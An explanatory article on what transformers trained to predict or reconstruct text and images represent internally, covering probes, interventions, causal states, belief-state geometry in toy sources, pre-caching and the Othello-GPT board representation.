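# What uniform neural networks learn inside when they are trained to reproduce text and images

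## What are a uniform architecture, a proxy task and an inner representation?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by running the program on examples. Most of the large AI models of the 2020s, including those behind chatbots, are networks with a single repetitive design. Developers first train them to fill in blanks, such as the next word of a document or the missing part of a picture. They don't program in what a noun is or that a chair has a back, and they don't reserve parts of the network for grammar or knowledge of furniture. Researchers who examine the trained networks nevertheless find internal activity that tracks facts of roughly this kind, though not always cleanly. How this structure arises and how far anyone can rely on it are open research questions.

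### Networks, layers and training

Engineers call a network's adjustable numbers weights. A layer of the network takes in a list of numbers (a vector), forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Activations differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

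Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad an output was. For every weight w, calculus supplies the slope of the loss L, that is, how fast L would rise if w rose a little. The procedure then moves each weight a small step downhill,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the step size, and repeats this on fresh examples many thousands of times.

### The transformer

The uniform architecture is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The first step is to cut the input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, the model adds information about the token's position, and the vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Every block has the same two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer.

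Attention moves information between positions. At each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the position's current vector by a matrix of weights. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others and takes a weighted sum of the values:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices containing the queries, keys and values, d is the number of dimensions in each key, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask stops each position from using later positions, which contain the token it has to predict. The feed-forward layer is a small two-layer network that runs on each position separately, using the same weights for all of them.

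Neither part replaces the vector it works on; each adds its result to it. After k layers the vector at a position is therefore a running sum,

h_k = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_k(h_{k−1}),

with h_0 the original token vector and f_i the i-th attention or feed-forward layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In their vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream through one matrix multiplication and "writes" to it through another, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless something cancels it. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Strip out all the blocks, and what remains can learn only which token tends to follow the present one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any use of wider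 context has to come from the blocks.

The same machinery works on pictures. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into square patches and treated each patch as a token in a nearly unmodified transformer. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. At the start of training the model has no information about which patches are neighbours, and has to learn all the spatial relations between them. Convolutional networks, the earlier standard in vision, come with some of this knowledge in place, because each of their layers combines only nearby pixels and treats every region of the picture alike. That head start counts when data are scarce. With the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet collection the transformer finished a few percentage points behind comparable convolutional networks; with 14 to 300 million images it matched or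 beat them. (These models learned to classify labelled images, so the experiment bears on the architecture and not on proxy tasks.)

In older AI systems, by contrast, a designer who wanted a machine to answer questions about a scene would write a parser for the grammar, a separate store of facts about the scene, and rules for reasoning over those facts. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used a hand-made "block world" to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that handcrafted models of this kind could not cope with more realistic settings. But anyone studying such a system could tell where its model of the world was, because a designer had put it there.

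The blocks in a uniform architecture share a plan, but each has its own weights, so different blocks can end up doing different jobs. Current models also vary the plan. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with 62 blocks, vectors of 3,072 numbers and a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens. The feed-forward part of each block holds 256 small networks called experts, and a learned router picks 8 of them for each token. The name is a little misleading, since no engineer assigns an expert its subject. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which 26 of the 27 layers have experts and the first does not. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), other recent models, among them Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Kimi K3, use full attention in only a minority of layers and variants that need fewer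 computing resources in the rest.

Such choices can affect a model's performance. When MiniMax's engineers restricted part of the attention in their model to a window of nearby tokens, its score on one test with inputs of 128,000 tokens fell from 90 to 72. But the departures concern how much computation a model needs and how much of the input its attention covers. None of them sets aside a part of the network for grammar or geography, so the networks are still uniform in the sense that matters here.

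### The proxy tasks

A proxy task is a training task whose answers come from the data itself. Engineers choose it hoping that training on it will give a network abilities they want for other purposes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks with one template: the network receives some view of the data, its output should match some target, and a loss measures the difference between the two. The main cases are listed below, where x is the data and x̂ is the network's output.

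| Task | Input | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | All tokens before position t | The token at t | −log p(actual token) |
| Plain reconstruction | The whole of x | x itself | Squared error, ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Denoising | A corrupted copy of x | The clean x | Squared error |
| Masked reconstruction | The visible part of x | The hidden part | Squared error for pixels, −log p for tokens |
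| Latent prediction | The visible or earlier part of x | A learned vector standing for the rest | A distance between vectors |

For a text of T tokens, the full loss for next-token prediction, known as cross-entropy, is the average over positions:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on for a cup of", and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.70, "coffee" 0.20 and all other tokens combined 0.10. If the next word is "tea", the loss at that position is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If it is "coffee", the loss is 1.61. A model that spread its probability evenly over MiniMax's 200,064 tokens would have a loss of 12.2 in either case. When the next word is "coffee", the gradient pushes the score of "coffee" up with strength 0.80 (one minus its probability) and the score of "tea" down with strength 0.70. Over many documents in which "tea" follows seven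 times in ten, the pushes on "tea" cancel out when the model gives it a probability of 0.70. So the ideal output is the true distribution of the next token given the context. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) treats the masked version for text as the same problem, except that the context is the surrounding tokens instead of the preceding ones.

The idea is much older than neural language models. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to Andrey Markov, who modelled language as a chain of symbols in the early twentieth century, and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 predicted characters from a table of counts.

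In plain reconstruction, a network with enough capacity can copy the input to the output and reach a loss of zero without learning anything useful. Designers therefore usually pass the data through a narrow middle layer or add some other constraint. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov's autoencoders of 2006 are the standard example. Denoising, which Pascal Vincent and colleagues proposed in 2008, penalizes copying because the copy would include the noise. Masking, which removes part of the input, became a standard training task for text in 2019 with BERT, a language model from Google, and for images in 2022 with masked autoencoders.

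In latent prediction, the network also produces the target. *NITP* (2026), for example, trains the final vector at one position to point in the same direction as the vector that an early layer computes for the next token, and adds this loss to ordinary next-token prediction. A network trained only on latent prediction could predict its own targets perfectly by mapping every input to one constant vector, so every such method needs something to prevent this collapse.

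The tasks are less distinct than the table suggests. *NITP* aside, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that next-token prediction has the form of a latent-prediction task. Write h for the vector that summarises the context and w_y for the output vector of token y. The loss is then −h·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h·w_v). The first term pulls the context's vector towards that of the token that came next, and the second, a sum over the whole vocabulary, keeps the vectors from collapsing together. The argument concerns only mathematical form, so it doesn't settle the practical dispute over whether pixels or latent vectors make the better target for images and video.

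Current products are not trained on any of these tasks alone. Liu and colleagues pre-trained their model on 7.1 trillion tokens, with a side task of predicting one further token alongside the main task. They then trained it on curated mathematics and science text, example answers, and pairs of better and worse answers, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. MiniMax attributes most of its model's practical ability to the stages after pre-training. Anything a researcher finds inside a released chatbot may therefore result partly from those later stages, so the clearest evidence about proxy tasks comes from networks trained only on those tasks.

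### Representations, and how to read them

A representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces, viewed as carrying information about something. In a transformer it is usually the residual-stream vector at some position and layer. The individual numbers in that vector need not mean anything by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it accordingly, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations and don't treat single coordinates as special.

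The standard tool is a probe, a small model that learns to read a chosen variable from the network's activations while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, w·z + b, from the activations z. It is kept simple because a powerful probe might work the variable out on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Even a simple probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe that seems to detect parts of speech may be detecting word frequency, which correlates with them. A probe can also memorise which word has which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which each word gets a random label. If the probe does just as well on this task, its original score reveals little about what the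 network represents.

Even if the probe passes these checks, the network may not use the variable. For example, a toy network might have two inner activations, z₁ and z₂, where z₁ is 1 when a sentence is a question and 0 otherwise, and z₂ is 1 when it is in French and 0 otherwise. Its output, a score for a French next word, is y = 3z₂. A probe with weights (1, 0) identifies questions with perfect accuracy, but changing z₁ by hand from 0 to 1 leaves y unchanged, while changing z₂ from 0 to 1 raises y by 3. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the general case, in which one part of the activations holds the variable and the rest of the computation depends only on another part. This can happen in transformers because the residual stream carries information forward whether or not any later layer uses it.

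Changing activations by hand is called an intervention, and it tests whether a network uses the information that can be read from them. Some interventions delete a direction from the activations, and others swap in the value it would have had on a different input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that readability and use can differ in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the positions where the objects were, but replacing the activations there no longer changed the answer. In middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count.

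*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap for a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting the same number of features flipped 6% when they mattered only to the probe, and 1% when they were chosen at random. This is one concept in one model, but it is enough to cast doubt on findings that rest on probing alone.

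Interventions have weaknesses too. An edit that disrupts the activations broadly will also change the output, so the edit must change only the target variable, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses. A position can also influence the answer by passing on an intermediate signal without holding the variable of interest. The convincing cases combine a probe with an intervention.

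### When does a representation amount to a world model?

The idea of a "world model" goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions on it. *Beyond World Models* (2025) notes that the term still has no accepted definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a definition that an experiment can test, built from the two tools just described.

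Their running example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. It contained a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The world W here is the reviewer, including their mood. Observation turns W into data X, the text. The first part of the network turns X into activations Z, and the rest turns Z into the output Y. The activations contain a world model M, in this case the reviewer's sentiment, if a simple function of Z gives the same result as a simple description of W. In this example, reading off the neuron agrees with what a human labeller would say about the review. The simplicity requirement is needed because, if arbitrarily complicated functions were allowed, almost anything would contain a model of almost anything.

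Three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute M straight from the data. Tables of which words occur near which already contain a rough linear map of some geographical facts, so finding that map inside a network fed with such tables would be no discovery.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function recovers M from the output. A network trained to label sentiment must represent sentiment somewhere.
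- It is *causal* if M predicts some aspect of what the network puts out, under intervention as well. Radford's group fixed the neuron at zero and got negative continuations, then at one and got positive ones.

The sentiment neuron passes the causal test, but it is an incomplete model because it does not by itself determine the next character. Li and colleagues expect that partial models, perhaps valid only for some kinds of input, are the most one will find in general-purpose systems. Their definition is also less demanding than Craik's. A network meets it by tracking the present state of something, such as the board position produced by a list of Othello moves, and need not simulate what would happen next. This seems a sensible standard for networks trained only to reproduce data, though "has a world model" in this sense is a much weaker claim than "can plan".

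They deliberately leave accuracy out of the definition. A program could perfectly predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game. A program that kept track of the board would get exactly the same loss. Every proxy task in the table has this limitation, because its loss depends on the network's inner workings only through the output, and the gradient changes each inner weight only according to its effect on that output. (Latent prediction does score a vector inside the network, but doesn't specify what that vector should represent.) Li and colleagues, in their comparison of causal and traditional representation learning, give the example of a network that predicts video frames accurately from a feature that blends several physical causes, without representing any of them separately.

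Training still produces one particular internal arrangement. The data, the architecture and the learning rule must together determine whatever the task leaves open, and it is hard to find out how much each contributes.

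## Why would predicting data require a model of what produced it?

A network's loss depends only on its output, but the network cannot get some outputs right without certain information, so training on outputs can also affect what it computes internally. The best-known informal statement of this idea comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a system that learns to imitate people could ever do better than people. Sutskever answered that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that such a system learns statistics, but argued that because the statistics of human writing come from people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, the system would have to learn something about these to capture the statistics well.

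As stated, this is an intuition, and "understand" could mean many things. A more exact version supports part of what Sutskever said, under conditions he didn't mention.

### The lowest possible loss

Let p(x) be the true probability that token x follows some context, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The expected cross-entropy loss after that context is

−Σₓ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

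The entropy of the next token, H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x), measures how unpredictable the token is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], measures how far the predicted distribution q is from the true distribution p. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. In the kettle sentence, the true probabilities are 0.70 for "tea", 0.20 for "coffee" and 0.10 for a single third word, so the entropy is 0.80. A model that gives "tea" 0.50 and "coffee" 0.40 has an expected loss of 0.90, and the extra 0.10 is the divergence.

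The average loss over a whole body of text therefore reaches its minimum only if the model gives the true conditional probabilities after every context that occurs there. If two contexts call for different probabilities, a network at the minimum must produce different outputs after them. It computes its output from its final activations, so these have to differ as well. (Squared error, the usual loss for pixels, demands less. Its minimum lies at the average of the possible targets, so a network can reach it without representing their full distribution.)

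This requirement is much weaker than requiring a model of the source. Activations that distinguish contexts only by the probabilities of the next token would meet it, and those probabilities may reveal little about the process that produced the text. The stronger conclusion follows from what a predictor must retain to keep predicting as the text continues.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives an exact answer. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat every method of prediction as a way of sorting possible pasts into groups, with the same forecast for every past in a group. No grouping can predict better than the complete past, but storing the complete past takes a lot of memory, so they look for the grouping that predicts equally well with the least memory. They measure memory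 as the entropy of the groups, roughly the number of bits needed to record which group the observed past belongs to.

The best grouping puts two pasts together exactly when they give the same probability to every possible future:

past ~ past′ if P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for all futures

Shalizi and Crutchfield call the resulting groups causal states. They prove that, for sources whose statistics don't change over time, no other grouping of the same size or smaller predicts as well. One can picture building the groups by first putting together pasts that give the same odds for the next symbol, then splitting these groups wherever the odds for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on until no group splits further.

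With the resulting causal states, unlike the coarse starting groups, the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025). A predictor can therefore discard the past, keep only the current state, and update it indefinitely as new symbols arrive.

Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use the word "causal" in an extremely weak sense, meaning that one kind of event regularly follows another. They define causal states only by the probabilities of observable sequences, so two mechanisms that produce the same sequences with the same probabilities have the same causal states. For example, a fair coin and a fair die read as odd or even produce bits with the same probabilities, so a predictor of those bits doesn't need to tell them apart. Perfect prediction therefore requires a model of only those features of the source that affect the probabilities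 of the data.

### A worked example

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the theory with a source called Zero-One-Random, which emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It is a hidden Markov model, meaning that it moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Its three states are S₀ (about to emit 0), S₁ (about to emit 1) and S_R (about to emit the random bit).

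Imagine an observer who knows this rule but starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. The observer's belief state η is a row of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x.

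Before the first token, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 1, S₀ cannot have produced it. S₁ always emits 1 and leads to S_R, so it contributes 1/3 to S_R. S_R emits 1 half the time and leads to S₀, so it contributes 1/6 to S₀. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 1/2, gives a belief of 2/3 on S_R and 1/3 on S₀. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Tokens so far | Belief in S₀ | Belief in S₁ | Belief in S_R | Chance that the next token is 1 |
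|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After 01 and after 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the observer knows exactly which state the source is in after 01, but not after 10. If the next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 if the history was 01, and 1 if it was 10. A predictor that kept only the next-token odds would have treated the two histories as the same, so it couldn't tell which of these tokens comes next.

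The example also shows that a predictor has to learn both the rule of the source and how to infer the source's current state from the tokens so far. Generating such sequences would require only the rule and three states, without any belief like (1/3, 0, 2/3).

### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers contain such beliefs. They trained small networks only to predict the next token, using four layers, 64 numbers per vector and a context of ten tokens. Because they had designed the sources, they could compute the ideal observer's belief after every possible input. They then fitted a linear probe, b ≈ Wa + c, to predict the belief b, which is a whole probability distribution, from the activations a.

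The main test used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then emits a token, and each state has a different token that it emits 85% of the time. A belief about which state the source is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. After a single A, the point is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), close to one corner. Each token has its own formula for updating the point. Because the same three formulas are applied repeatedly, the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

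Looking for this fractal is a demanding test, because such an intricate shape is unlikely to appear in a network by accident. Shai and colleagues found a two-dimensional plane within the 64-dimensional activations of the last layer in which the points closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the fitting error fell along with the loss. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target's fractal shape but removed its connection to the contexts. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle, which shows that regression doesn't produce the fractal from just any sufficiently large set of numbers.

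In Mess3, the next-token odds and the beliefs vary together, so it cannot show whether the network keeps more than the odds. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a source that emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 distinct belief states, many of which share the same next-token odds. For every pair of belief states, they measured the distance between the network's representations. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token odds much less closely, with an R² of 0.31.

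But the beliefs could be read only when the regression used the activations of all layers together, not from the last layer or any other single layer. The theory allows for this, since the last layer only has to produce next-token probabilities and can lose distinctions that don't affect them. This result is somewhat less secure than the Mess3 one, because the regression had many more numbers to draw on and the shuffling and held-out controls come from the Mess3 test. Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations in either case to see whether the predictions changed accordingly. They showed that belief states can be read from the network, but they say they did not test whether the network uses them for Bayesian updating.

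### Why keep what the next token doesn't need?

The theory settles the question for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single state forward. They lose any information they drop from that state. An optimal one must therefore store 01 and 10 differently, because it will need the difference a step later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can attend to the original tokens again at later positions, so in principle it could work out the belief from scratch each time.

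Training nevertheless pushes a transformer to store useful intermediate results. Later positions read from earlier ones through attention, so the loss on a later token depends partly on computations at earlier positions, and its gradient adjusts those computations too. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use "pre-caching" to mean computing something that is useless for the present token because it will help with a later one. Under their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the present token may also be the ones that help later. To test which explanation holds, they devised myopic training, which blocks the gradient from a later loss to the activations at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those activations, but training no longer adjusts them to be more useful later.

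Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the network received a random number xₙ and a switch that determined whether it had to return xₙ or, with probability p, the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. A two-layer network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one per position in the first layer and add up ten of them in the second. The sine computed at position n is useful only for later answers. Ordinary networks reached losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic ones stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, the loss of a network that always answers zero. Ordinary networks computed the sines even when p was 0.01, which gives each sine a 90% chance of never being needed.

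On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. A GPT-2 network with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier tokens at all reached 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Most of what later positions used was apparently breadcrumbs. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in a family of models of up to 2.8 billion weights, though these runs started from normally trained weights.

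Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a far larger gap than Wu and colleagues did, 3.29 against 2.53, for tiny models of children's stories. Different methods may explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues still let a later position train the key and value matrices through which it reads earlier vectors, whereas Rofin and colleagues also blocked that. So it is hard to put a single number on how much pre-caching matters for language.

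Rofin and colleagues point out another route, circuit sharing, which doesn't involve preparing for future tokens. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature improves next-token prediction at some positions, training builds weights that compute it, and those weights also compute it at other positions, whether or not the feature is useful there. To measure the routes separately, they retrained a network with the same starting weights and data order, and split every update into the parts due to the immediate next token, pre-caching and shared weights.

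They applied this to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and looked at squares that did not affect which moves were legal next. The immediate next token contributed nothing measurable to the representation of these squares. Pre-caching contributed a little (a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.05 in their units), and shared weights apparently contributed more (2.93 to 9.91). A probe read these squares less accurately than the ones that mattered for the next move, but better than chance.

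We would expect this if the pressure to keep a full state is real but indirect. It also suggests that "information about the future" need not involve anything like planning. In Google's Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that features that mainly affected later predictions were, if anything, less useful than other features for predicting upcoming tokens from the activations with a linear map.

### How attention approximates a belief update

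The update formula is recursive, because each belief comes from the previous one. A single attention layer cannot work this way. It handles all positions at once and can only add up contributions from individual tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best belief that a layer could build under this restriction:

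b = π + Σₛ [Pr(S | zₛ) − π]

Here π is the belief before any token has arrived, S is the current hidden state and zₛ is the token at position s. Each token adds the correction it would justify if it were the only token the observer had seen. Take a version of Mess3 in which each state persists with probability 0.7 and emits its most likely token 60% of the time. After A and then B, the true belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17), while adding the separate corrections to π gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13). The result is close but wrong because it ignores how the evidence from the two tokens interacts.

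In a one-layer transformer trained on this version of Mess3, the activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the approximate beliefs. The feed-forward layer then reshaped it to match the true beliefs. The theory also predicts that the influence of a token n places back should shrink as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to one particular other state. The measured attention weights matched this prediction.

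When x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the influence of past tokens has to alternate in sign. Attention weights come from a softmax and cannot be negative, so a single attention head should fail here. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a one-head network did predict worse and had an incomplete belief geometry. Adding a second head, which supplied the negative contributions, fixed both problems. This supports the belief account more strongly than a good probe score does, because it connects the source's hidden states to a specific weakness in the network and to the change that fixes it. However, the result covers only one family of sources, the match was weaker when tokens carried much more or much less information about the state, and the researchers have no formula for the feed-forward step.

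*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a network that predicts the steps of a walker on a grid. The walker takes 20 steps (left, right, up or down) and must finish at a set point, and the network predicts each step from up to seven earlier ones. In one variant the walker returns to its start, in another it ends at either of two points, and in a third it has to avoid obstacles. The walker's position and the number of steps so far contain everything relevant to the rest of the walk, but the next-step odds contain less. In the obstacle variant, for example, there are three positions from which the walker can move only up or down. The odds of each move are the same at all three, but what is likely to happen afterwards differs.

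All the transformers reached the lowest possible loss, and in all three variants the attention layer built much the same map. Three quantities, the average horizontal step, the average vertical step and the logarithm of the time, accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in the activations just after attention. The network stores left and right, and up and down, as vectors that point in opposite directions, and attention averages them over all steps so far. Multiplying this average displacement by the time gives the position. The feed-forward layer then converted the shared map into each variant's next-step odds. The map kept positions distinct even when their next-step odds were identical, as the whole-future argument predicts.

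But that argument can't be the full explanation. Some of these transformers had only one layer, so the computation for later tokens couldn't use the activations that follow attention, and any extra information in those activations couldn't help with later tokens. The researchers suggest that averaging the steps takes little computation and gives the position with almost no extra work, while discarding the surplus information would take more. They also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same loss. Probes could recover the position from these too, but the networks mixed it with other information and had no separate stage for it. A probe can therefore find the position either because prediction requires it or because the architecture makes it easy to compute, and the probe alone can't show which.

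### What the argument doesn't cover

The result about causal states concerns perfect predictors, and no language model predicts perfectly. A model can miss a large distinction and still have a loss close to the minimum if the distinction rarely matters. Suppose a network treats two different histories as the same, and so gives even odds to two outcomes when it could have been certain of one. This adds 0.69 nats to the loss each time, but if the situation comes up once in 10,000 tokens, it adds only 0.00007 nats to the average. A network with limited capacity will usually reduce its loss more by predicting common patterns slightly better. So a low loss on a large body of text is only weak evidence that a network tracks any particular hidden variable, unless that variable often changes the prediction.

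A network trained on real text cannot represent belief states perfectly. The theory applies to language in the formal sense that any source of token sequences can be described as a hidden Markov model, possibly with infinitely many states. But Shai and colleagues point out that even for a realistic board game, a complete belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A network could hold it only in compressed form, and the theory of optimal prediction doesn't specify which distinctions the compression should preserve.

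Minimizing the loss also constrains a network's predictions only in contexts that occur in the training distribution. Zero-One-Random never produces 000, so the update formula divides zero by zero for that sequence, and a network could predict anything after it without adding to its loss. This matters little for a toy source, but a great deal for anyone who hopes that a network has learned a rule it will keep applying in unfamiliar situations. The grid-walker experiments don't test this kind of generalization, because they used the same distribution of walks for training and evaluation.

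The loss also doesn't reward using less memory. A perfect predictor must distinguish histories that need different predictions, but it can also distinguish histories that need the same one. The lookup table for noughts and crosses is the extreme case, with a separate entry for every sequence of moves. Shalizi and Crutchfield's proof singles out causal states by requiring the least memory as well as the best prediction, while cross-entropy measures only prediction. If trained networks do merge equivalent histories, the cause must be their limited size, their architecture or the way they learn.

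A network can represent the required distinctions in many forms. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves the exclusive-or task perfectly, but its belief states are not linearly readable. So nobody could have deduced from the loss that their own networks would store beliefs in a way a linear map could recover, and this result is a discovery about training by gradient descent.

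## What have networks trained on sequences been found to represent?

Shai and colleagues recovered belief states for sources with a handful of hidden states, and nobody edited those belief states to see whether the predictions changed. Board games offer a harder test. A written record of moves doesn't show the board, but the position determines which moves are legal next, and anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the record. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess for this purpose in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). With suitable notation they could prompt a network about the position and check its answers, but they did not look for the board in its activations.

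### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a representation of the board in a network trained on records of Othello games. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A square's colour can therefore change many times after someone plays there, but the records list only the squares played.

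Their network, Othello-GPT, was a transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers per vector. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are full at the start. It received neither the rules nor any information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%.

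They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 to 29% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. A probe this flexible might have learned to compute the board by itself, but the same kind of probe on an untrained network still got about 26% wrong. So training had put information about the board into the activations, apparently in a nonlinear form.

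To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed one square in its internal board. They kept the weights fixed and applied gradient descent to the activations x,

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where α is a step size and L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is the altered board. They repeated the edit in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise restored some of the original information. The altered board has its own set of legal moves. If there were ten, say, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it missed.

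After the edit, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On another 1,000 boards that legal play can never produce, they averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. These results show that the network used its readable internal representation of the board to make predictions. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have associated those boards with any game in its training data.

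### What a probe's labels can hide

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same network. They changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") rather than as black or white. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with at most 75% with black and white.

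The reason is simple arithmetic. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Write a black disc as +1 and a white one as −1. Then

colour = m · t.

No weighted sum of m and t gives this product, which is the exclusive-or in another form. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which would explain why Li and colleagues needed one. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 47% of all squares. If it guesses the colours on the other squares at random, it should get roughly 74% right overall, very close to its actual score.

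The relative labels suit the network's task because Othello's rules are the same for both players. A network that stores "mine" and "yours" can use the same procedure to find legal moves on every turn. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's past moves, and others only to the opponent's.

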